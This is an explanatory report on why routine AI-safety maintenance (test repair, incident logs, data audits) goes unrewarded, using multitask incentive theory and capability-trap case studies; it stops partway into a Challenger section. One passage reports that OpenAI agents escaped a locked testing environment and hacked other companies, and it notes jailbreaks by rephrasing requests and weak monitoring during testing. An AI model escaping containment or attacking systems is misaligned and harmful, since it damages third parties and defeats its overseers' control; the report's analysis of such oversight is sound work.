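# Incentives for routine, unrewarded safety work inside AI companies

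## What is routine safety work in an AI company?

Routine safety work is the recurring work of maintaining an AI company's existing safety measures. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce code or operate a computer, and employ people to keep those models from causing harm. Some of these people do this maintenance, while others do new research, such as developing a method for studying a model's inner workings, or build new safeguards, such as a filter against dangerous requests.

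There are three main kinds of routine safety work in an AI company. Evaluation maintenance means finding and repairing faults in the tests that a company already runs on its models. Incident logging means recording when a model caused harm or came close to it. Dataset auditing means systematically checking what a dataset contains, where it came from and whether the company should use it. Staff can spot a fault in any of these, agree that somebody should repair it, and still not repair it. One explanation is that no particular person gains from repairing it.

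Each kind of upkeep belongs to a different stage of a model's life. Developers first collect data, and dataset audits take place then and whenever someone adds more. Next, developers train the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside its network. In later training, the model often practises in training environments, which are simulated tasks whose scores shape its later behaviour. Developers test the model along the way and again before release, and evaluation maintenance supports this testing. Customers then use the model. Incident logging mostly concerns this last stage, though a model can also cause an incident during testing.

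### Evaluation maintenance

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores the result. A task also needs an environment to run in, and there can be mistakes in the task, the grader or the environment.

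Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public evaluation of 89 technical tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to act on a computer. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of them. In one, the grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions never mentioned this, so an agent could do everything they asked and still fail. The fix was to add this requirement to the instructions. Most of the work in such a repair is examining the failed attempts, deciding whether the agent or the test was at fault, checking that a known correct solution still passes, and getting a maintainer to approve the change.

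Anthropic tried several ways of organising evaluation work and settled on dedicated evaluation teams that own the core infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests. AI agents can do some of this work. Buchanan and colleagues had agents gather evidence and propose repairs, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were repaired, and the agents missed more than a quarter of the tasks that needed repair, so a person still had to judge each case.

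Without this upkeep, a benchmark score can badly misrepresent what a model can do. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then noticed that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive software scaffold, so the repairs do not account for the whole gain. Such faults are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of 168 benchmarks that found critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks.

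These are mostly tests of skill, where a fault tends to make a model look less capable than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same fault can make the model look safer than it is. If a company tests whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, and the task is broken so that no model could pass, the model scores zero and looks harmless. Anthropic advises that a score of zero over many attempts usually indicates a broken task rather than an incapable model, but people have little reason to investigate a result that reassures them.

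### Incident logging

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent tries to delete a customer's files, but they survive because the customer has a backup. The incident log is the internal record of both, including their causes and the follow-up.

Writing a log entry is clerical work that also takes some investigation. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (Henderson, 2017), the people involved in a significant outage of one of Google's online services must write a post-mortem. It covers the impact, a timeline, the root causes, what worked and what did not, and a list of actions, preferably filed as bugs assigned to specific people. It is supposed to focus on the problem without blaming anyone. An AI company's log needs much the same fields, plus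 a record of what the model did.

Specialists run the system around these entries. In 2026 Anthropic advertised for an *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement*, at a salary of $310,000 to $375,000. The manager organises the on-call rota, keeps the written procedures that staff on duty follow, reports on volumes and trends, and tracks referrals to law enforcement. According to another Anthropic advert, reposted by Inference Jobs, some of the role's most valuable work comes after the emergency, in gathering data on patterns and root causes and making sure that other teams carry out the fixes. An older advert, reposted by The Rundown AI, was for a risk manager whose duties included learning from near misses.

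If nobody keeps the incident log, each team remembers only its own accidents, and the next team repeats them. Nobody can tell whether a type of event is becoming more frequent. Near misses are the most likely to be forgotten, because they have no victim to complain.

### Dataset auditing

An ordinary audit of training data starts with a new batch of web pages, books or code. The auditor draws a sample and checks whether the company has permission to use the material, whether it contains private information, and whether it includes anything the company has decided to keep out. The auditor also looks for questions from the company's own evaluations, because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. The engineers who assemble the data are the natural people to do the audit, with lawyers checking the permissions. They record the data's sources,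 its contents and what was removed, and somebody must update the record when the data changes.

Skipping the audit is expensive to undo. Training spreads a document's influence across the whole network, so an engineer cannot simply delete it afterwards. The sure remedy is to train again, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawsuits are the most visible sign of data problems to outsiders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) mentions nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against model developers. A lawsuit is weak evidence of a missing audit, though, because the company may have known exactly what data it was using and thought the use was lawful.

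### Safety work that people see

Published research is the easiest safety work for outsiders to see. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 24% were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. None of the 11 categories was upkeep, but this is weak evidence of how much upkeep the companies did, because the study counted only papers and repairs seldom lead to one. Success in published research means writing papers that others cite, and Strauss and colleagues found that each of the three companies had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the American universities they tracked.

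In a release report, a company describes a new model and its test results. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Success means a finished document that regulators, customers and journalists can read on launch day.

New safeguards are visible too, because the company can announce them and outsiders can try to break them and report that this has become harder. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

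Successful upkeep is hard to notice because its results are tests that give right answers, accidents that do not recur and lawsuits that are never filed. Delaney and colleagues list three reasons for a company to do safety research: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of its products. Repairing a grader does little for reputation if nobody knew it was broken. The CORE-Bench repair is an exception, worth publicising because it more than doubled the score of the company's own model. A repair to a test for dangerous abilities may also raise the score, but then the company has a more worrying model and more work to do before release.

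### How engineers and researchers earn rewards

Pay at the leading companies is high, and much of it comes as shares. OpenAI's stock awards average about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, according to Globes' *1.5 מיליון דולר לעובד* ("1.5 million dollars per employee", January 2026), an Israeli newspaper article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. In August 2025 OpenAI also gave one-off bonuses, some worth millions, to part of its research and engineering staff.

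Google's promotion process is the easiest to examine because several people have described it, though they cover its engineers in general rather than Google DeepMind in particular. According to Henderson, in 2017 employees or their managers made nominations, the employee wrote a self-review, colleagues and the manager added theirs, and a committee decided, with another committee for appeals. Google changed this in 2022. Managers now have the main say, according to RetailWire's *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process* (2022), and annual ratings have names such as "Transformative Impact" and "Outstanding Impact". Fortune (2022) adds that promotions still happen twice a year. According to the careers site Taro, the manager writes an assessment for a committee to discuss, and the candidate needs clear artifacts that prove the work.

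Ratings also affect pay. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that from 2026 Google gives more of its bonus and share budget to top performers, and pays for this by slightly reducing the multipliers for people with middling ratings.

An engineer who has spent six months repairing tests has little to show in such a process. Google's *Eliminating Toil* (2016), from its handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, defines toil as work that is manual, repetitive, automatable and without lasting value, and sets a goal of keeping it below half of each engineer's time. According to the handbook, Google rewards grungy work when it is unavoidable and has a large effect, "but you can't make a career out of grunge". By the handbook's definition, most evaluation repair is not toil, since it takes judgement and leaves a permanent improvement. People in the field call it toil anyway. A practitioner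 did so in the 2026 QCon AI talk *Agent Evals Your Whole Org Can Write and Keep Running*, and also called the work "unsexy".

Individual engineers tell similar stories. Osmani writes in *21 Lessons From 14 Years at Google* that removing code never earns an engineer a promotion, although a system often benefits more from losing old code than from gaining new code. In Warp's *The Google Incentive Mismatch* (2022), another engineer recalls putting off polishing a product to work on projects that would look better to a promotion committee. Both are personal recollections used to support an argument, and neither is about safety.

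Credit takes other forms as well. Henderson notes that Google judges its research scientists partly on their publications, so being listed as an author on a paper helps a career. A former OpenAI engineer wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info, 2025) that leaders there have historically risen by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that researchers largely choose their own problems. If a problem seems boring or already solved, probably nobody will work on it. The engineer's proudest memory is launching a coding product that a small team built in seven weeks. The engineer also wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety systems, though most of the results were unpublished. But where people choose their own work, a company needs some other way to find someone for the dull tasks.

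### Known gaps and why they stay open

A known gap is a safety weakness that someone in the company has identified and nobody has fixed. An unknown gap is one that nobody there has noticed yet. Terminal-Bench, though a shared public test and not a company's internal one, shows the difference. Its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks within months of release. When Buchanan and colleagues did their audit, 14 of the 28 faulty tasks were new discoveries, and earlier audits or public reports had already flagged the rest. More searching is the cure for unknown gaps. It does nothing for a known one except add to the list. (A report is also only a claim, as Buchanan and colleagues point out. Someone has to confirm the fault before there is anything to repair.)

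A known gap may stay open because nobody can fix it. Users can still get harmful answers from well-defended models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and no developer has a complete remedy.

A fix may also not be worth the effort. Buchanan and colleagues could have tuned the time and memory limits separately for every Terminal-Bench task. They reasonably settled for a simple rule, because tuning would have required many repeated runs and one more subjective choice.

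The remaining possibility is that a repair is worth making, but the person who would have to make it has no reason to. Let *c* be the effort and money a repair takes, *B* its benefit to everyone it affects, and *b* the part of that benefit that goes to the person who would have to make it. A repair is not worth making when *B* is smaller than *c*. The problem arises when *B* is larger than *c* but *b* is smaller. This can happen inside the company, where an engineer gains less than the employer does, or between the company and the public, where the company gains less than the public does. These gaps are the subject here because changing the rewards can close them.

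From a distance, all three cases look the same, because the item just stays on the list. An observer with some access can tell them apart. If the company can't fix the problem, there will be failed attempts, and other companies will usually be stuck on it too. Inability is an unconvincing explanation if a rival has fixed the problem, or if the company has fixed the same fault in another product. If the company judged that the fix wasn't worth the resources, there will be a record of that decision, such as an estimate, the name of whoever accepted the risk, and perhaps a date for reviewing it. If nobody gains from the work, there is usually no decision, only a report that has no owner and that people keep agreeing is important.

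The best evidence that a fault went unrepaired for lack of reward comes from cases where only the rewards change. If a manager starts counting repairs towards promotion, and the same staff with the same tools fix a year-old fault within a week, then ability was not the obstacle, and cost probably was not either. A repair that follows a newspaper story is harder to interpret. The publicity may have given someone a reason to act, but it also raised what the company stood to lose, which may have made the repair worth its cost. Staff explanations are limited evidence, since "we didn't have time" fits both a sound judgement about cost and a job that would have earned nobody anything. Cost estimates are also somewhat suspect when they come from the people who would have to do the work.

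## Why does a gap stay open when everyone agrees it should be fixed?

An invented example shows how a repair can be worth making and still not happen. Staff at an AI company know that its safety test for AI agents passes agents it should fail. Repairing the test would take $60,000 of staff time, and the repair would last about a year, until new models made the test out of date. While the test stays broken, there is a 2% chance each year of an incident that does $50 million of harm. The company would bear $2 million of that in refunds, legal costs and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining $48 million.

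Multiplying the harm by its probability gives the expected yearly loss. For society, this is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, so a $60,000 repair is well worth the money. For the company, it is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000. A company that considers only its own profit will not spend $60,000 to save $40,000, so it leaves the test broken even if everyone there agrees that it should be fixed.

Now suppose a better tool cuts the cost of the repair from $60,000 to $30,000, so that the company would gain $10,000 a year by making it. The repair may still not happen if the engineer who has to do it has a product launch to finish and would get no credit for the repair. The obstacle is now the engineer's incentive rather than the company's. Making the company pay for more of the harm would still leave the engineer without credit, and a $60,000 repair would still lose the company money even if the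 engineer got credit for it.

Real companies don't know these numbers so exactly. If the yearly chance of an incident were 3% instead of 2%, the company's expected loss would be $60,000 and it would break even on the more expensive repair. Nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened, so a manager who would rather not pay can easily find an estimate that justifies waiting. The example also leaves out the capability trap, in which neglect can slow down later work.

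### Harm that falls on other people

The $48 million is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. A factory creates an externality when it pollutes a river that its owners don't drink from. The company in the example would make the $60,000 repair if it expected to bear at least $3 million of the harm, which is 6% of the total, but it expects to bear only 4%.

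The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the conditions that make a company's share of the harm small. The harm may be spread thinly over many people, arrive late, be hard to trace to its source, or fall on people who have no dealings with the company. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm and may never have been a customer.

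Companies can't always shift the harm from an incident onto others, though. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. A company that expects this sort of disruption has more reason to fix its tests than one that considers only refunds and legal fees.

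### Competition between companies

The $60,000 in the example covers only staff time. If the company has to delay a release until somebody repairs the test, the delay may cost far more, because customers can go to a competitor that did not wait.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes two employees who emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives gave the release date as their reason for leaving this gap open, replying that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously and recognised a need to move faster on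 security. The newspaper saw the messages, but the rest of the account comes from employees who spoke anonymously, and better monitoring might not have stopped the attack.

Economists often describe such a situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two forces behind the race, using a model in which three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. The first force is also an externality, but between competitors. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three, and each counts only its own share of that loss. The second force is the contest itself, since arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize.

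With the paper's illustrative numbers, competing companies finish a critical period of development in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. This greatly changes the chance of a catastrophe. Gan attributes 65% of the difference to the contest if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if it has a 25% chance. Both percentages are averages, because the contest's share depends on which force Gan removes first. The results describe a scenario, not real companies, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose the scenario's racing speed. The model holds safety effort fixed, so it applies to repairs only when they slow a company down.

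In the same model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down only part of the way. AI companies make a similar argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

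This is a reasonable argument about pausing for months, but a weak one about repairing a broken test. Anthropic's new policy (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt. A $60,000 repair that delays nothing plainly belongs in the first group. Competition explains a delay in repairing the test only if the repair would hold up a release or take staff away from one.

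Competition can also push companies to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several businesses that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Safety accidents cost these businesses money, so a business that reduces them lowers its costs and takes sales from its competitors. As a result, the businesses in the paper's model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

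The supplier, however, may spend too little on safety. It pays for safety work before it negotiates fees, so its customers keep part of the gain. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, the supplier faces no liability or loss of reputation from accidents, so it benefits from safety only through those fees. The analysis covers errors such as offensive replies and bad advice, but not catastrophes. Within those limits, it suggests that the company that built the AI model may have the weakest incentive to keep a test working, although a repair there would help every customer.

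In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how competition for recruits can also help. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a race to the top, but accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. However, it depends on recruits knowing about the practice, and few people choose an employer based on how well it maintains its test graders.

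### What the engineer gains from a repair

The repair pays for itself at $30,000, so the company's owners would want it done. But the engineer who would do it gets almost none of the $10,000.

Owning shares may make staff care about the company's overall success, but it gives them very little reason to repair one test. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that stock market listings could value OpenAI and Anthropic in the trillions of dollars. At a company worth $1 trillion, an engineer with $1.5 million of shares, about the average award at OpenAI, would own 1.5 millionths of the company, so their part of the $10,000 gain would be 1.5 cents.

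The company could reward the repair directly, but it would have trouble judging the result. Even if the test stays broken, the chance of an incident is only 2% a year, so a company that never repaired it would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. A manager who judged engineers by what went wrong would usually see no difference between one who repaired the test and one who ignored it. A new feature is much easier to judge, since the manager can see whether it launched and how many people use it.

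### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of a worker who divides effort between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it cannot. In its examples, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and a factory worker paid according to output takes less care of the machines. In an AI company, the measured task could be building new features and the unmeasured one repairing tests.

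The engineer chooses how much effort, meaning time and attention, to put into features (*t₁*) and repairs (*t₂*). The employer cannot see effort directly. It has a noisy measurement of feature effort, *x = t₁ + ε*, and no measurement of repair effort. The error *ε* averages zero and covers luck, such as a competitor launching the same feature a day earlier. A higher variance, *σ₁²*, makes the measurement less reliable. The engineer's pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus of *b₁* for each unit of *x*.

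Three other things matter:

- The cost function *C(t₁, t₂)* is what the effort costs the engineer personally, in tiredness and in other uses of the time. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.
- Risk aversion, *r*, is how much the engineer dislikes uncertain pay. A bonus makes pay depend partly on luck, and the engineer would give up ½·*r*·*b₁²*·*σ₁²* of pay to avoid this. The employer has to make up for it in salary.
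- The benefit function *B(t₁, t₂)* is what the work is worth to the employer. It leaves out any benefit to outsiders, unlike the *B* used earlier for a repair's benefit to everyone.

The engineer works on features until one more unit of effort costs as much as the bonus pays. Repairs pay nothing, so the engineer works on them only until more effort would become a burden. That can still be a fair amount, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work and will do it for a fixed wage. The employer, who knows that the engineer will respond in this way, chooses the bonus that makes the employer's benefit, minus the engineer's effort cost and the cost of risk, as large as possible. The answer is:

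*b₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))*

*B₁* is the employer's gain from one more unit of effort on features, and *B₂* is the gain from one more unit on repairs. *C₁₁* is how fast the cost of an extra unit of feature work rises as the engineer does more of it, and *C₂₂* is the same for repairs. *C₁₂* is how much an extra unit of feature work raises the cost of an extra unit of repair work. It is zero if the tasks do not interfere with each other and positive if they compete for the same time and energy.

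The numerator is the net value of extra effort on features. Each extra unit displaces *C₁₂/C₂₂* units of effort on repairs, each worth *B₂*, so the formula subtracts that loss. The denominator reduces the bonus further when the engineer dislikes risk or the measurement is noisy. The formula holds as long as the engineer puts some effort into both tasks.

When *B₁*, *B₂*, *C₁₁*, *C₂₂* and *r·σ₁²* all equal 1 and the tasks do not interfere, so that *C₁₂* is 0, the best bonus is 1/2. If *C₁₂* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. If *C₁₂* is 0.9, it is 0.1/1.19, or about 0.08. Raising the bonus by one unit raises effort on features by *1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)*, and each unit of that increase lowers effort on repairs by *C₁₂/C₂₂*. The table compares each bonus with no bonus.

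| How much the tasks compete (*C₁₂*) | Best bonus (*b₁*) | Change in effort on features | Change in effort on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | +0.44 | −0.40 |

In the last row, even a tiny bonus moves a lot of effort, and nearly all the extra work on features is taken from repairs. If the employer forgot about repairs and paid the 0.50 bonus, repair effort would fall much more. At *C₁₂* = 0.5, it would fall by 0.33 instead of 0.19. In the extreme case, an hour on one task is an hour less on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured task is also essential, the best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

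The company's weak incentive also weakens the engineer's, because *B₂* includes only what repairs are worth to the company. If it also included the harm that repairs prevent for outsiders, and doubled as a result, the best bonus at *C₁₂* = 0.5 would be zero. In the running example, repairs benefit society 25 times as much as they benefit the company. So even a company that sets the best bonuses for its own purposes will reward features too heavily from everyone else's point of view.

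### Do bonuses really crowd out unmeasured work?

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the best test, a field experiment run between 2009 and 2012 with 126 factory workers at five firms in China. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The firms counted how much each worker produced, but they checked the quality of less than 5% of the items and did not record who had made them. Workers received a bonus for output above an hourly target in one round, and only a letter encouraging them to work hard in another. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every item.

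Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and increased the defect rate by 72.4% relative to its usual level. Workers on a flat hourly wage responded most, with output rising by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. For workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7%, and the increase in defects was not statistically significant.

The piece-rate result may be more relevant to AI companies, whose engineers already have strong reasons to produce visible work. In the researchers' version of the model, an extra bonus changes little for people with such incentives because they have already moved much of their effort to the measured task. A new bonus scheme might therefore do little further harm to test repair at these companies, and if a study found no change after one was introduced, the existing rewards could still be harmful.

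Earlier evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues review studies in which paying for quantity did not damage quality, and note that in many of these the employer could see the quality. Workers paid a piece rate for fitting car windscreens, for example, had to replace faulty ones at their own cost. In another case, a journal paid its referees to submit reports on time, and the reports came in faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew who had written them, were just as good, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

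So crowding out seems to depend heavily on whether anyone can trace poor work to a person. Test repair is partly protected, because a company can easily look up who made a repair. But it usually can't tell who failed to make one, since a known gap often has no owner. The comparison with factories is also imperfect, because the factory workers cut corners on the items they were making, over a few days, while an engineer who skips a repair leaves a separate job undone, perhaps for months.

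### Staff who care, and careers

Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake. Hindustan Times quotes an Anthropic safety employee who would gladly destroy their own equity for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition asking the US government to support an international way to slow AI development. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, but people with these views probably do some repairs that nobody rewards.

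The multitask model can include staff who care about safety, as workers who put a lot of effort into the unmeasured task before any bonus exists. A bonus for features still draws some of that effort away, so they will do more repairs than people who don't care, but fewer than they would if features paid less. Caring about safety also doesn't necessarily mean caring about a particular grader. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe may reasonably think that a new research result will help more than one repaired test, and if every engineer thinks so, nobody repairs the tests. Having staff who care doesn't solve the company's side of the problem either. The two OpenAI employees cared enough to write to executives, but the executives had a release date to meet.

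Careers are harder to fit into the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that it best suits pay over a short period, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, while a promotion may reflect several years of work. In that time, colleagues learn who keeps the tests running, and a manager who listens to them can reward that work. But a promotion that depends on launches works like a very large bonus for features. Other employers strengthen this incentive because they can see a launch or a published paper but not a repaired grader. A company that changes its promotion rules can therefore alter only part of what its engineers stand to gain from visible work.

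## Why does skipping maintenance look like success at first?

The multitask model covers a single period of work, so it leaves out what later happens to the neglected task. A pump that nobody services keeps running for a while. In the meantime, the factory has more hours for production and a smaller maintenance bill, and the manager who cut the servicing can report good figures. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe a capability trap, in which cutting upkeep raises output now but weakens the process later, leaving even less time for upkeep. They developed the idea from more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors.

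### The four loops

Output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Managers compare output with a target and usually find it too low. Most are reluctant to add staff or equipment, so they have to get more out of what they have.

One way to raise output is to work harder. A working week that is 20% longer might produce 20% more, but only while the overtime lasts. The other way is to work smarter, by servicing machines, training people and finding the causes of defects. This raises the output of every later hour, but it takes time and sometimes fails. Improving the yield of a simple machine takes a few months, while improving something as complex as product development can take several years.

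People can do both production and maintenance until they run out of spare hours. Then they take shortcuts, such as skipping scheduled maintenance or leaving documents unwritten. Output rises at once because those hours go into production, and capability has not yet had time to fall. A software engineer who skips the documentation finishes the project on time, but has a harder time fixing the bugs weeks or months later.

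The reinvestment loop reinforces either choice. As capability rises, people meet their targets with time left for further improvement. If it falls, they need more hours to reach the same target, and they take those hours from upkeep. In most of the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied, the loop was driving capability down.

Suppose a team works 100 hours a week, normally 80 on production and 20 on upkeep. When the process is in good order, each hour of production makes one unit. Without upkeep, capability would fall by 2% a week, and the 20 hours are just enough to prevent this. Now suppose the team stops all upkeep and spends all 100 hours on production.

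| Weeks since upkeep stopped | Weekly output if the team never resumes upkeep | Weekly output if it resumes upkeep in week 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 80 | 64 |
| 20 | 67 | 67 |
| 63 | 28 | 74 |

Output jumps by 25% and stays above its old level for 11 weeks, so anyone who reviewed the decision after two months would call it a success. Resuming maintenance looks like a failure at first. Output immediately drops to 64 because the team gives up 20 hours of production while the process is still worn, and for about nine weeks the team makes less than it would have if it had kept skipping maintenance. A year after resuming, it makes more than twice as much as it would have otherwise. Repenning and Sterman get curves of the same shape when they simulate a hypothetical process, and call the two patterns "better-before-worse" and "worse-before-better".

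### The lesson managers draw

A manager who sees low output must decide whether the process is bad or the staff aren't trying. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more productive hours per person each week. The manager suspects slacking and applies pressure. People gain two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by gradually giving up training and process improvement. The manager can't fully see where the hours came from, only that output has risen by six hours' worth. If the manager attributes all six to harder work, they overestimate its effect by a factor of three.

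Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the gain comes soon after the pressure while the damage builds up slowly. The damage may appear months or years later, when it looks as if the staff are slacking again. Staff also help to hide the damage. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them overstated progress and hoped somebody else's faults would come to light first. When managers discover the shortcuts, they conclude that they were right not to trust the staff, and they watch them more closely.

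The fieldwork behind this part of the theory is in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002). It compares two programmes under the same executive in one division of an American carmaker, using company records and 64 interviews with 56 people. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other, meant to speed up product development, mostly failed. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, and the engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools. Repenning and Sterman picked a clear success and a clear failure and interviewed people after both had ended, so hindsight may have coloured the answers. They also built the theory from these cases, so the cases can't count as a test of it.

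Over time the mistake affects who gets promoted. A firm with a worn-out process has many crises, and it rewards the people who save a late project or keep a production line running, while those who prevent crises have no rescue to point to. The people it promotes tend to favour others like themselves, until the senior managers are mostly people who made their careers in emergencies. One project leader attributed their own rise to this when speaking to Repenning and Sterman. In the multitask model, the employer knows that upkeep is valuable but can't measure it, whereas an employer in the capability trap may sincerely believe that the people who handle emergencies are its best.

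### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, but that its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman explain how cost cutting can cause this. Vital machines have to be fixed when they break, so a manager with a smaller budget can only cut planned servicing. More machines then break, and repairing them takes mechanics away from the remaining planned servicing.

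A Du Pont team built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game in which staff ran an imaginary plant for a few hours and saw costs rise before they fell. About 1,200 people had attended the workshops by the end of 1992. Plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. With each doubling of operating experience, the time between pump failures grew by 12% at the plants that adopted the programme and by 5% at the others.

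Nobody assigned the plants at random, so those that joined may already have had better managers, or enough slack to send people to workshops. Part of the 27-point difference in costs might therefore have appeared without the programme. The paper doesn't report how many plants joined or what made the others comparable. Later, company-wide job cuts limited the programme even though it was saving money. A member of the team had recognised the risk that once problems become rare, managers move people elsewhere and the problems come back.

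BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had played the game and were expecting this. The average time between pump failures eventually went from 12 to 58 months, and the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The evidence is weaker than Du Pont's, because there was no comparison group and the figures come from conference papers about the programme and a personal communication from one of their authors. BP also announced in 1996 that it would sell the refinery, and a few months later that it would close it. Some people left, and those who stayed had their jobs to save, which is a strong incentive in itself. (Another company bought the refinery in 1998 and kept it open.)

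One problem at the Lima refinery was much like a known gap. A team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem, and how to solve it, for eight years. Assuming the same saving each year, the delay cost the refinery about $12 million.

Neither inability nor cost can explain such a delay. Repenning and Sterman attribute it to the staff's belief that they had no time for improvements and couldn't make a difference. The incentives in the previous section would explain it just as well, since the workers would have received little of the $12 million. The programme changed people's beliefs and organised them into improvement teams at the same time, and Repenning and Sterman don't say whether the repair came before or after the threat of closure. So the case shows that a cheap and valuable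 repair can wait for years, but it doesn't show which change led to the repair.

The cases as a whole are also limited as evidence, because the researchers chose to describe successes, which they say were exceptions among the firms they studied. According to *The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference abstract, empirical work on the theory had until then centred on manufacturing and petrochemicals.

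### When exceptions become the standard

A company can also let its standards slide while carefully examining the evidence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets. NASA had for years been finding damaged O-rings after flights.

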